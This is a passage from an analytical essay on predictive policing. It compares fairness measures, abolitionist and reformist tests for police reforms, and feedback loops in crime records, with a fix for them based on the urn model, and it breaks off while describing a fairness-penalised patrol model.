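A flag is equally reliable in both districts, so the model has predictive parity. But a quiet block in Eastside is more than twice as likely as a quiet block in Westside to get patrols it doesn't need. This follows from a formula that holds for any such forecast:

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

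Here *f* is the false-alarm rate, *p* is the share of squares that have a burglary, *v* is the share of flags that are correct, and *d* is the share of burgled squares that the model flags. In the example *v* and *d* are both 0.5 in each district, but *p* is 0.2 in Eastside and 0.1 in Westside, so the false-alarm rates have to differ. An engineer could lower Eastside's rate by flagging only the squares the model is surest about. Eastside flags would then be correct more often than Westside flags, so police would patrol Westside on weaker evidence. The districts can match on *f*, *v* and *d* together only if the model makes no mistakes or *p* is the same in both.

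In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly labelled them high risk more often than white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores had predictive parity, and both claims could be true.

Accuracy can also mislead, like every measure based on recorded crime, because a model can look accurate by predicting arrests that patrols produced. A vendor's claim of equal accuracy is therefore much more informative for burglary than for drug crime.

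Salib thinks critics make too much of the conflict between measures. A model can improve on the present arrangement by every measure, even though no model can be perfect on all of them. Suppose judges overestimate every defendant's risk, and overestimate Black defendants' risk the most. Replacing them with an accurate model would remove the extra penalty and so reduce the gaps in both wrongful detentions and detention rates. Salib is right to ask whether the tool is fairer than what it would replace. For patrols, though, there is little evidence to answer this, because the Los Angeles trial kept no detailed record of stops.

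### What abolitionists ask

A department could reach a disparity ratio of 1 without making fewer stops, so abolitionists reject the measure as a goal. In Defector's *Prison Abolition Is Pragmatic*, the social scientist Jon Ben-Menachem writes that abolitionists want to end police violence, not distribute it equally between White and Black people. He therefore supports only reforms that reduce police power, staffing and technology.

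The best-known version of this test is a chart by Critical Resistance (2022), which applies the same questions to a list of popular reforms. In These Times' *Beware of Police “Reforms” That Reinforce the Very System Killing Us* reprints the questions, which are whether a change reduces police funding, challenges the idea that police increase safety, reduces the tools, tactics or technology police have, and reduces the scale of policing. Body cameras fail because they cost money, give police another means of surveillance and suggest that policing is safe when officers do it properly. More training fails for similar reasons. Changes that pass include capping overtime pay, withdrawing from military-style exercises and shrinking the force. Abolitionist Futures' *Reformist reforms vs. abolitionist steps for UK policing* adapts the chart for Britain.

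The chart has no row for predictive policing, but its questions are easy to apply. Buying a fairer forecasting product fails on funding and technology. Cancelling the contract passes on technology, but passes on funding only if the money leaves the police budget. It doesn't reduce the scale of policing if the same officers keep patrolling the same hours. An auditor can answer these questions from budgets, contracts and staffing records. The question about whether police increase safety can't be answered this way, because the answer depends on how politicians and campaigners present the change, and no record will show how residents interpreted it.

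Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022) offer a fuller test in *Reforms for Radicals?*. They list five features of a radical reform. It shrinks the system doing harm, as when campaigners got San Francisco's supervisors to refuse an $80 million state grant for a new jail. It relies on a different way of organising public life, as when schools hire counsellors in place of police. It shifts power to the people most affected; a coalition in Nashville, for example, trains residents to help set the city budget. It acknowledges past harm and tries to repair it, perhaps by paying compensation or making a new law retroactive. Finally, it improves the material conditions of the people affected, or at least doesn't make them worse.

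They judge that body cameras have none of the five. On the last, they cite an eighteen-month study of more than 2,000 officers that found no discernible effect on complaints or use of force. But no reform they examine has all five, not even the one they rate highest, Chicago's reparations ordinance for survivors of police torture. They describe the exercise as "a discussion rather than yes or no declarations".

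A council can't use that as a pass mark, but it can use the features to find questions that the fairness measures miss, such as who asked for the change, who will control it, and what happens to the people the old system got wrong. If a city closes a programme like Operation LASER but doesn't tell the people wrongly listed as chronic offenders or correct their records, it has done nothing about the past harm.

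The fifth feature is the most likely to divide the two camps because it depends on what happens to crime. Stahly-Butts and Akbar go too far when they say in a footnote that there is no evidence that policing reduces crime, since the Los Angeles trial is some evidence that it does. Salib also cites a body of research, including a study of police layoffs in New Jersey's two largest cities, for the view that even moderate across-the-board cuts raise serious crime. Salib adds that poor and non-white people would suffer most from the increase. If that's right, a badly designed cut would fail the abolitionists' own test.

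### Bias-impact

Salib wants to use predictions to shrink policing and prisons, and noticed that such cuts can look bad on the usual fairness measures. Salib asks readers to imagine a country whose population is 12% Black and whose 1,000,000 prisoners are 33% Black. It has 330,000 Black prisoners, 210,000 more than the 120,000 it would have if prisoners matched the population. A new sentencing policy then cuts the number of prisoners to 100,000 with no rise in crime, but 40% of those who remain are Black.

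Judged by shares, the country has become less fair, since the Black share of prisoners has gone up from 33% to 40%. But there are now 40,000 Black prisoners where a population match would give 12,000. The excess has fallen from 210,000 to 28,000, or by 87%. This percentage is the bias-impact of the policy:

$$B = \frac{(A_1 - F_1) - (A_2 - F_2)}{A_1 - F_1}$$

*A* is the number of people in the disadvantaged group who suffer the harm, and *F* is the number who would suffer it if the policy were fair. The subscript 1 means before the change and 2 means after it.

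Salib defends the measure with an example from school segregation. When a school turns away a girl because she is Black, the wrong is what happens to her. Even if her case leads White families to leave, so that the school ends up with a higher proportion of Black pupils, she has still lost her place. Salib concludes that discrimination matters mainly because of the people it harms, so we should count them. Salib concedes that a skewed distribution can matter in itself, for example because it signals whom a society values.

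I find this persuasive as an argument for counting people, but the arithmetic can't establish that the 210,000 are in prison because of their race, as Salib describes them. It measures only how far the racial makeup of the prison population departs from that of the general population, and differences in crime, as well as prejudice, could account for part of that gap. Salib uses population share to keep the example simple and says readers can substitute another idea of fairness, but the result can depend heavily on which one they choose.

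Bias-impact also resembles an existing measure. If a city's population stays the same and population share is the standard, bias-impact always equals the percentage fall in the difference between the group's rate and everyone else's, which is close to the measure PPIC used for California's stops. Bias-impact makes sense only for things people want less of. If police were distributing quick responses to burglary calls, a fall in one group's "excess" would be a loss to that group.

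### Four fixes for an invented city

Consider an invented city of 100,000 people, with 30,000 residents in group B and 70,000 in group W. Police make 10,000 stops a year, and 6,000 of them are of people in group B. That is 20 stops per 100 B residents and 5.7 per 100 W residents, a disparity ratio of 3.5. If stops matched the population, 3,000 would be of B residents, so the excess is 3,000. The council has four proposals:

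- Rebalance patrols. Engineers adjust the forecasts to spread patrols more evenly. Police still make 10,000 stops, and 45% are of B residents.
- Cut stops. Police use predictions to make only the stops most likely to find something serious. Stops fall to 2,000, and 65% are of B residents.
- Drop the tool. The city cancels the software and keeps the patrols. Police make 10,000 stops, and 58% are of B residents.
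- Drop the tool and a patrol unit. Stops fall to 5,000, and 60% are of B residents.

| | Stops of B | Stops of W | Disparity ratio | Excess stops of B | Bias-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3.5 | 3,000 | |
| Rebalance patrols | 4,500 | 5,500 | 1.9 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Cut stops | 1,300 | 700 | 4.3 | 700 | 77% |
| Drop the tool | 5,800 | 4,200 | 3.2 | 2,800 | 7% |
| Drop the tool and a unit | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 1,500 | 50% |

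A council that goes by the disparity ratio will rebalance patrols and rank cutting stops last of the four options, below doing nothing. But rebalancing shifts 1,500 stops from B residents to W residents without reducing the total. If most stops are pointless, W residents will now bear some of the pointless stops that B residents bore before.

Cutting stops does by far the best on bias-impact and leaves both groups with the fewest stops. W residents gain more in proportion, which is why the ratio gets worse, but B residents gain far more in absolute terms, with about 16 fewer stops per 100 people compared with 5 for W residents. Salib's demanding Super Difference Principle accepts a less equal distribution only if no practicable alternative leaves the worst-off better placed and the group that was worst off gains the most. Among these four proposals, cutting stops meets both conditions.

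Abolitionists would choose to drop both the tool and the unit, which reduces technology and scale, and also funding if the council moves the unit's money elsewhere. Cutting stops reduces only scale, and dropping the tool alone reduces only technology. A council that counted the answers to Critical Resistance's questions would therefore score those two proposals the same, though cutting stops spares B residents 4,700 stops a year and dropping the tool spares them 200.

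Abolitionists have a good reply to this. Police who keep their officers, money and software can bring back the missing 8,000 stops next year, while a city can't reinstate a disbanded unit so quickly. That's true, but cuts to the police don't always last either. Salib notes that cities that cut their police budgets after 2020 later raised them above their earlier levels.

The table lacks the figures needed for the two measures that involve patrols. Suppose, for simplicity, that patrol hours are divided between the groups' neighbourhoods in the same proportions as stops. Equal police share would then favour rebalancing, which would give B neighbourhoods 45% of patrol hours, the closest to B's 30% of the population. The police-to-crime ratio depends on B neighbourhoods' share of the burglaries and robberies that victims report. If that share is 45%, rebalancing gives them a ratio of 1. If it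 is 60%, the present allocation already does, and rebalancing would cut their ratio to 0.75.

Bias-impact also depends on what counts as a fair share. Suppose the council decides that, given where crime happens, half of all stops could fairly be of B residents. The present excess then drops from 3,000 stops to 1,000. Cutting stops now has a bias-impact of 70%, and dropping the tool and a unit still has 50%. But rebalancing scores 150%, because B residents would have 500 fewer stops than their fair number. A score above 100% means that the disparity has reversed, so a council that simply picked the highest score here would create a new unfairness.

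The table contains no crime figures. If disbanding the unit led to 300 more burglaries, mostly in B neighbourhoods, the figures in its row would stay the same. The police-to-crime ratio and equal accuracy use crime figures, but both could stay the same while burglaries rose everywhere. Stahly-Butts and Akbar's fifth feature would cover the increase if someone counted the victims. Whichever test a council chooses, it should also ask for the number of victims in each group before and after the fix.

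### Is the abolitionist line clear enough to use?

The abolitionist criteria depend on telling reforms that shrink policing from reforms that help sustain it. Abolitionists drew this line because they think reforms have often been used against them. In The Nation, Kaba and Ritchie cite the campaign group Campaign Zero, which responded to the 2020 protests by proposing eight changes to police rules. The group claimed, based on contested data, that these would cut police killings by 72%. Kaba and Ritchie say the proposals in effect undercut demands to defund the police. Butler (2025), in *The Reformist Trap*, makes a similar argument from history. Reviewing a history of punishment by the legal scholar Judith Resnik, Butler reads its record of failed reforms as a case for abolition, although Resnik still hopes that the right legal principle could make punishment humane.

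Akbar doesn't reject all reform. She argues that a non-reformist reform differs from an ordinary one because it goes beyond what courts and lawyers can deliver, accepts open conflict, shifts the balance of power and builds organisations that prepare people to govern. Even an effective change in police rules does none of this if officials design and enforce it.

Daniel Fryer, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, argues in *Reforming Abolition* that the line between reformist and non-reformist reforms is too vague to guide anyone. He gives the example of a law requiring police officers to carry personal liability insurance. The law might make officers less violent, which would be a step towards abolition, or it might improve the image of the police and strengthen them. Fryer's best evidence comes from Akbar, who imagines a campaign to cut a large police budget by 5%.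 An abolitionist group backs the cut as a first step, while a reformist group backs it in the hope of restoring the police to a proper size. Akbar thinks the demand is non-reformist only if it is part of a longer struggle.

This makes it hard to judge a proposal on paper. In the invented city, the same motion to drop the software and the patrol unit could be a reformist reform or a non-reformist one, depending on who had campaigned for it and what they did next, even if the savings and the fall in stops were identical. That distinction may help an organiser decide where to focus, but it is of very little use to an auditor.

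Fryer's second objection is that the line leads abolitionists to oppose changes that would help people now. California's Proposition 47 reduced some felonies to misdemeanours and applied the change to people already in prison. Gilmore opposed it, arguing that it reinforced the idea that some people deserve prison. Within three years it had led to the release of almost 4,700 people. Rachel Barkow's *Promise or Peril?* (2023) argues that people in prison suffer when abolitionists turn down such gains for the sake of a goal that is unlikely to be reached for generations, if ever. Barkow is writing about prisons, and accepts that some abolitionists support improving conditions for people now in prison. The argument applies at least as well to policing, where a fairer patrol plan might spare someone a search tomorrow.

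Ben-Menachem's reply to Barkow is about Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex. In 2019 the city council approved a plan to build four new jails and then close Rikers by 2027. Abolitionists opposed it and asked for immediate releases and closures, warning that a later mayor could keep the old jails as well as the new ones. The jail population fell below 4,000 during the pandemic, but the city didn't demolish any jails. Under the next mayor the population rose to nearly 6,000, and nineteen people died in the city's jails in 2022.

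Ben-Menachem was on the losing side of that fight, but the example is a good illustration of the danger of accepting harm now in return for a benefit that a future government has to deliver. It's a much weaker argument against Proposition 47, whose benefits came quickly and didn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. A council can apply the same distinction to predictive policing, where a drop in stops this year is worth more than a vendor's promise to fix the model in the next version.

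The two also disagree about backlash. Barkow argues that calls to defund the police helped bring about bigger police budgets and state laws to stop cities from cutting them. Salib's figures show that the share of Democrats who favoured defunding the police fell from 41% in June 2020 to 25% in 2021. But homicides rose over the same period, and Ben-Menachem points out that police budgets had been growing for decades. He adds that Baltimore's mayor, one of Barkow's examples, reversed cuts only after a federal judge threatened to fine the city over them. I think Barkow is probably right that the slogan put some voters off, but the claim that it helped cause the budget increases needs better evidence.

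Barkow's strongest case is the closing of thousands of American state mental hospitals in the twentieth century. A coalition of reformers and fiscal conservatives closed them, with a plan to replace them with care in the community. The conservatives wanted to save money, and the coalition broke down when it was time to fund community care. Most former patients got no support, and many became homeless or ended up in trouble with the law. Fryer worries about similar allies today, since a libertarian who votes to abolish a police unit may well vote against the youth workers who were supposed to replace it. For the council with the patrol unit, the obvious precaution is to put the cut and the replacement in a single vote.

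Fryer also asks why some abolitionists condemn the police for their history but want to expand and reform the courts, which upheld segregation. I haven't seen a convincing answer. If abolitionists can judge courts by what they might do in the future, a reformer can ask them to judge the police the same way.

In an article on prison abolitionism and artificial intelligence, Youngjae Lee warns that abolitionists who call reformers agents of oppression may lose allies just as governments are deciding how the criminal justice system will use AI. Some scholars, including Salib, think abolitionists should welcome AI tools that reduce the reach of police and prisons. Others expect the tools to produce more biased surveillance.

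Fryer quotes Kaba's simpler version of the line, which is to support reforms that don't make it harder to dismantle the system later. An auditor can apply that test to a specific proposal. A ten-year contract for fairer forecasting software, with a new analysis unit whose jobs depend on it, makes the system harder to dismantle. A one-year contract that the council can cancel, run by existing staff, mostly doesn't, though both might reduce the disparity ratio by the same amount.

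## Correcting the data

Councils that want to compare police with crime and developers of forecasting software both need a count of crimes, which they usually take from police records. If the records are skewed, an obvious remedy is to correct them before use. This can work, but records go wrong in several ways, and correcting one fault may not fix the others.

### How a crime becomes a record

A crime appears in a police database only if someone reports it or an officer notices it, and the police then record it as a crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) defines the reporting rate as the number of crimes in the database divided by the number that happened. Nobody knows the second number, but surveys that ask people whether they have been victims give an estimate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in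 *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, quote the American survey for 2018, in which victims had reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

If every neighbourhood reported only half its burglaries, the squares on the map would still rank in much the same order. The map is distorted when the share of crime that gets recorded varies from place to place or changes with what the police do. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives evidence of both. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy, with the largest share in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Public smoking is unlikely to have risen twentyfold. In Milwaukee, researchers estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police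 officers beat Frank Jude.

Some records are also false. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York commanders said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints.

A fall in recorded crime can mean that people have stopped calling the police, and a rise can mean that they have started again. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivian crime policy, makes the chance of reporting depend on trust in institutions and counts simulated crimes and simulated reports separately. A rise in recorded assaults after a police reform may be a sign of success, because more victims may now trust the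 police enough to report.

### The Oakland study

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) set the agenda for this debate. Lum and Isaac worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work for truth commissions and war crimes tribunals. They wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that the police had not produced, and they chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use. They built a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the census, and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each small square of Oakland, California.

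Their estimates spread drug use fairly evenly across the city, with more in the more populated areas. In the police records, however, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The researchers then ran PredPol's published formula on the records for every day of 2011 to see which squares it would have picked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been in those squares at about twice the rate of White residents, though the two groups had similar estimated drug use.

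They also simulated what would happen if patrols found more crime wherever they went. Each day they added 20% to the crimes recorded in the squares the formula had picked, and fed the result into the next day's forecast. The formula predicted that crime would be more and more concentrated in those squares.

PredPol says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve the company's actual predictions. These are fair objections. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland file included drug incidents without an arrest, and that the argument was about any model that learns from uneven records. Isaac adds that in emails from 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company could predict for San Francisco's police.

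The reply is good on drug crime but weaker on burglary. The 200-fold gap is strong evidence that drug records don't show where drug crime happens, even allowing for the assumption that people use drugs near home. The feedback result is less informative, because the researchers themselves added the extra 20%. Patrols probably raise the number of recorded drug offences, but they may lower the number of recorded burglaries by scaring burglars off.

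### How a small difference runs away

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model from probability theory to explain why the loop happens. In their model, a city has one patrol and two areas, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Each discovery therefore makes the patrol more likely to return to the same area, and the patrol can discover crime only where it goes.

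Suppose a day's patrol discovers a crime with probability *a* in area A and *b* in area B. If *x* is A's share of the balls, it is also the chance that the patrol goes to A, and so

$$\text{A's share of new records} = \frac{x\,a}{x\,a + (1-x)\,b}$$

Let *a* be 0.5 and *b* be 0.4, so that A has slightly more crime.

| A's share of patrols | A's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% |
| 60% | 65.2% |
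| 75% | 78.9% |
| 90% | 91.8% |

A's share of the new records is always larger than its share of the patrols, so its share keeps rising towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens however small the difference in how often patrols find crime in the two areas. If patrols find crime on 10% of days in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets almost every patrol.

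When the two areas have exactly the same amount of crime, the patrols settle at a split that depends on chance and on the records the city started with. If A begins with 30 records and B with 10, A will end up with 75% of the patrols on average, and no amount of further patrolling will reveal that the areas have equal crime.

### The correction

The loop arises because the urn counts discoveries without allowing for how many patrols it took to make them. The repair is to count a discovery with a probability that falls as the area's share of patrols rises. After a discovery in A, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is black, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. For a discovery in B, the second ball must be red. On any day, then,

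$$P(\text{add a record for A}) = x \cdot a \cdot (1-x)$$

$$P(\text{add a record for B}) = (1-x) \cdot b \cdot x$$

Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which cancels when we compare them:

$$\text{A's share of new records} = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.4} = \frac{5}{9}$$

The patrol share has dropped out, so the records settle at 5/9, or about 56%, wherever they started.

Suppose the patrol spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and discovers 450 crimes there, and spends the other 100 days in B and discovers 40. A then has 92% of the recorded crimes. The correction keeps one in ten of A's discoveries and nine in ten of B's, which leaves 45 and 36, so A's share falls to 45/81, or 5/9. An analyst who didn't want to throw records away could instead divide each area's discoveries by its share of patrols, which gives 500 and 400, the same ratio. Statisticians have used this second method since the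 1950s for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on figures from the Oakland study. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, though estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Without the correction, their urn sent every patrol to the first area. With it, that area's share of patrols settled near 61%, in line with the estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the urn with PredPol's formula, although its forecasts remained noisy. They changed only the records going into the formula, so a city could in principle do the same without seeing a vendor's code.

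Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can call from an area that has no patrol. If reports match the true rates and count for as much as discoveries, area A in the example ends up with about 58% of patrols, close to the correct 56%. The error grows when the areas differ more. With rates of 0.5 and 0.2, A gets 79% instead of 71%. So the loop does more harm in cities where crime is uneven enough for a forecast to be useful. The full correction filters only what officers discover and gives full weight to public reports from the area without a patrol. A department can't do this unless each record shows whether it came from an officer or the public.

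The correction also requires data on where the patrols went, and it relies on a large assumption, which Ensign and colleagues state openly, that a patrol discovers crime at the true local rate. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers in one search twice as many people and find drugs on 40% of their shifts instead of 20%, the correction would send two-thirds of the patrols to the more heavily searched district. It adjusts for how many officers went there but not for how they behaved, so it does little about prejudiced searches.

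The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a patrol that scares off burglars produces fewer records, so the software may move it away from a place where it was working. Engineers call this a balancing loop, because it counteracts the original change, and they call the Oakland kind a reinforcing loop. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating many possible futures of a system before anyone installs it, to learn which settings and which facts about the world most affect its fairness over time. That seems sensible for patrol software, since an audit on the day of installation can't detect a loop that takes a year to develop.

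### Leaving out what officers discover

A simpler repair is to drop arrests and drug and disorder offences from the data and keep the crimes that victims report. In the urn model, this ends the feedback loop. PredPol says it leaves out arrests and those offences, and HunchLab's developers said their crime data came from victims' reports.

An auditor should check which data a vendor has actually excluded. Richardson and colleagues note that some vendors leave out arrests and stops, where the bias is obvious, but are much less open about how they treat calls for service. It is also safer to sort records by who started them than by type of crime, since an officer may discover a burglary and a neighbour may report a drug sale.

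Cleaning the input also leaves officers free, as they were in the Los Angeles trial, to choose their tactics on arrival, including drug searches. Those searches no longer affect the next forecast, which is a real gain, but residents still have to put up with them.

### Relying on victims

Victims' reports are also biased, and Akpinar and colleagues studied how this bias affects forecasts. They used Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people, and the results show how many in each of 19 districts had been victims of crime and how many had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

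The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's survey figures, then deleted crimes at random so that only the reported share remained. They trained one copy of a model much like PredPol's on about four years of the reported crimes and another on all the crimes. For each of 189 days, each copy selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime. The researchers ran the whole exercise 50 times.

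The copy that saw every crime did well in all districts. The other sent patrols to places where people report.

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 100 residents in six months | 18 | 13 |
| Share of victims who reported | 13% | 28% |
| Reports per 100 residents | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Hot spots predicted, as a share of the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had more victims per head but Kennedy had more reports, so Kennedy got too many hot spots and Usaquén lost four-fifths of its own. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few people report crimes, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much real crime as a square in Kennedy to be picked as a hot spot. A much simpler model, a weighted average of each square's past crimes, made similar mistakes.

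When Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's forecast by its reporting rate, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, dividing by 0.13 makes each report count as nearly eight crimes. A square where two victims happened to call the police then shows 15 crimes, while an equally dangerous square where nobody called shows none. To fix that, a city would need a reliable reporting rate for every square, which they consider impossible to get in practice.

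The researchers knew the reporting rates exactly because they had built them into the simulation. Real cities have much less information. The American victim survey covers about 95,000 households but publishes rates only for the country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Such surveys also usually record where victims live, though people are often robbed elsewhere.

It isn't clear who gains from the distortion, either. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts with too many predicted hot spots were middle and working class. Isaac cites research in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes, but Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims were reported more often than those of any other pairing, at 44%. A forecast built on victims' reports may understate crime in Black neighbourhoods and leave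 people there waiting longer for help, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it overstates crime there.

Correcting for that would mean sending more patrols to the places that call the police least. Where residents don't call because they think burglary is too trivial to report, they might welcome the patrols. Where they stopped calling after a police beating, the correction would send them more police because they distrust the police.

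### Deleting the records of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues examine a worse fault, "dirty data", their term for records that come from corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including planted evidence, false arrests and manipulated statistics. They found thirteen American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive tools while under government investigation, or under a court-supervised agreement, for such practices. In nine of them, records from the unlawful period were available to train or inform the tool.

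"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" describes three places where records from unlawful policing may have entered predictive systems. In Chicago, such records went directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, the researchers judged the risk of this extremely high, and in Maricopa County, Arizona, officials had published too little for anyone to tell. The cases are evidence that forecasts were exposed to suspect records more than that the records distorted them, since the researchers could not rerun the forecasts without those records. But they do reveal a gap in how courts supervise police, because a court order may stop an unlawful practice but rarely deals with the records it left behind.

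Bad records can drop out of a place-based tool over time even if no one deletes them. The Los Angeles version of PredPol learned from one year of records, so the bad ones would be gone a year after officers stopped making them. The company has elsewhere suggested using two to five years. In a tool that scores people on their arrest histories, a false arrest could affect someone's score for much longer.

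Deleting bad records also can't restore missing ones, such as a complaint that a commander talked a victim out of filing. Richardson and colleagues argue that several kinds of manipulation can affect the same data at once, which makes it extremely difficult to separate good records from bad. If a department made unlawful stops for a decade, an analyst could delete the stop records but would still have to decide whether to trust burglary reports written by the same officers. The honest choice may be to start again with new records, which a department can do only once the unlawful practice has ended.

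### Is the fault in the data or the model?

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped to develop PredPol, thinks researchers should "detect and correct for biases in police data rather than rejecting such data" (quoted in Richardson and colleagues). He also tested how much bias the formula could tolerate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how he removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from a dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and then tried adding crimes in the same proportions. The formula's estimated values changed noticeably only after he had removed a lot of crimes, but adding 10% was enough to have a noticeable effect.

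This is somewhat reassuring about occasional misconduct by officers, but the real gaps are far larger than the ones he tested. Victims in some Bogotá districts were two and a half times as likely to report as victims in others. In Oakland, one area had 87 times as many recorded drug incidents as another where estimated drug use was not much lower. A stable formula also doesn't guarantee fair patrols, because patrols depend on how squares rank against each other.

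Brantingham and colleagues also compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when officers had the model's map with arrests on days when they had an analyst's, and found no significant racial difference. This comparison doesn't measure where police concentrate after long use of the model, as Semsar and colleagues object. It also can't reveal a bias that the model and the analyst share, and they could share one because both worked from police records.

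Chapman and colleagues (2022) blame the theory behind the model, which treats one crime as a sign of more to come nearby. They ran a simulated PredPol on invented crimes scattered at random, and after 48 days clear hot spots had formed. Semsar and colleagues are unconvinced. The simulation sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas each day, and it would have picked ten areas however the crimes were distributed. When Chapman's team switched off the feedback from patrols to records, the false hot spots didn't appear, which suggests that the feedback caused them, not the theory.

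Akpinar and colleagues attribute the bias to the data, since two different models made the same mistakes. But neither the data nor the model is a complete explanation. In the urn model, patrols report honestly what they find, and the method of drawing balls is harmless if the records are representative. The feedback loop requires both a rule that sends patrols where the records are and records that grow where the patrols go. A vendor who says the data are the police's responsibility and a police chief who says the forecast is the vendor's may therefore each be describing half of the fault. A council's contract should name someone who is responsible for the whole loop.

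### What each side makes of a cleaner dataset

For reformers, these results are mostly encouraging. Researchers understand the loop and have a correction for it, and excluding police-initiated records removes it. Uneven reporting remains, which reformers see as a reason to collect better data. Lum and Isaac could show the gap in Oakland only because they had a health survey to compare with the police records. Isaac, whose own study helped discredit the forecasts, still concludes that departments should not give up on analysis. He wants them to agree on priorities with residents and let outside experts review their tools.

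Barabas (2020) answers in *Beyond Bias* that collecting more data is a familiar kind of reform. In 2015, then FBI director James Comey responded to anger about police brutality by calling for more and better data on the people police arrest and confront. Barabas thinks this treats the problem as one of measurement and keeps attention on the people being policed. She writes mainly about the risk scores courts use before trial, but her objection applies just as well to maps.

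Barabas supports her argument with the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad's account of American crime statistics around 1900. Black Americans and European immigrants were both over-represented in prison. Influential scholars and reformers attributed the immigrants' figures to poverty and called for helping them, but took the Black figures as evidence of an inferior character. More accurate numbers wouldn't have changed that, because the same kind of number led to opposite policies. Barabas wants researchers to study how the state comes to treat people as criminals, and to hold officials to account, instead of measuring how dangerous people are.

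Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor, agrees that the source of the data matters but is more hopeful about algorithms. In *Discredited Data* (2022), she argues that pretrial tools produce biased results partly because their developers rely only on knowledge from police, courts and pretrial agencies, which she calls "carceral knowledge sources". Developers have traditionally dismissed the knowledge of the communities that criminal justice affects most. In her view, correcting police data would not be enough, but drawing on these communities' knowledge could lead to algorithms with fairer results.

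A project in Chicago shows that this can be done. Researchers wanted to offer jobs and therapy to the men at highest risk of gun violence. They found some with an algorithm that used police data, and others by asking local outreach workers whom they were worried about. Saifee (2026) describes the project in *Aggregation at the Bottom*, which argues that "data-driven" reform leaves out data gathered from below.

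Outreach workers can't rank every block in a city each morning, though, and neighbours have prejudices too. Their knowledge is probably more useful for deciding what a place needs than for updating a patrol map. It also depends on trust. Those workers were referring men for a job and therapy, and they might have named far fewer if the list had gone to a patrol commander. An abolitionist's main objection to a cleaner dataset is that the software still uses it to decide where to send police.

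Even so, the two sides want some of the same data. The correction for feedback needs a log of where patrols went and a note of who started each record. Barabas wants more scrutiny of officials, and a patrol log would provide some. Vehicle location records, which a council should ask for anyway, may already supply the log, and dispatch files may supply the note.

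## Building a fairness target into patrol allocation

The correction for feedback changes the records before a model uses them. An engineer can instead leave the records alone and build a fairness target into the calculation that allocates patrols. A fairness target would matter even if the records were perfect, because a department that followed them would still concentrate patrols in the neighbourhoods with the most crime. In *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, the criminologist Andrew Wheeler argues that people can adjust an algorithm to suit their objectives if they define fairness exactly, contrary to the popular view that algorithms are simply biased.

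### A price on unequal patrols

The best-documented attempt for patrols came partly from PredPol's own founders. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, started from the company's earthquake formula and changed the background rate. In the original, each square on the map simply has its own rate. In the new version, the rate depends on the square's average number of past crimes and on how many White, Black and Hispanic people live around it:

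$$\mu_g = e^{\,a \cdot z_g}$$

Here *z* is the list of those numbers for square *g*, and *a* is a list of weights, one for each number. PredPol advertised that its software left race out, but this version includes it because the program moves patrols between groups by changing the weights on the population figures. A city that bans race as an input to police software would therefore ban this fix too.

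The program then looks for the values that best explain when and where past crimes happened. It scores each candidate set of values with a log-likelihood, where higher is better:

$$L = \sum_i \log \lambda_{g_i}(t_i) - \sum_g \int_0^T \lambda_g(t)\,dt$$

The first part is larger when the predicted rate is high at the places and times of actual crimes. The second part subtracts the total number of crimes predicted, so predicting a high rate everywhere doesn't help.

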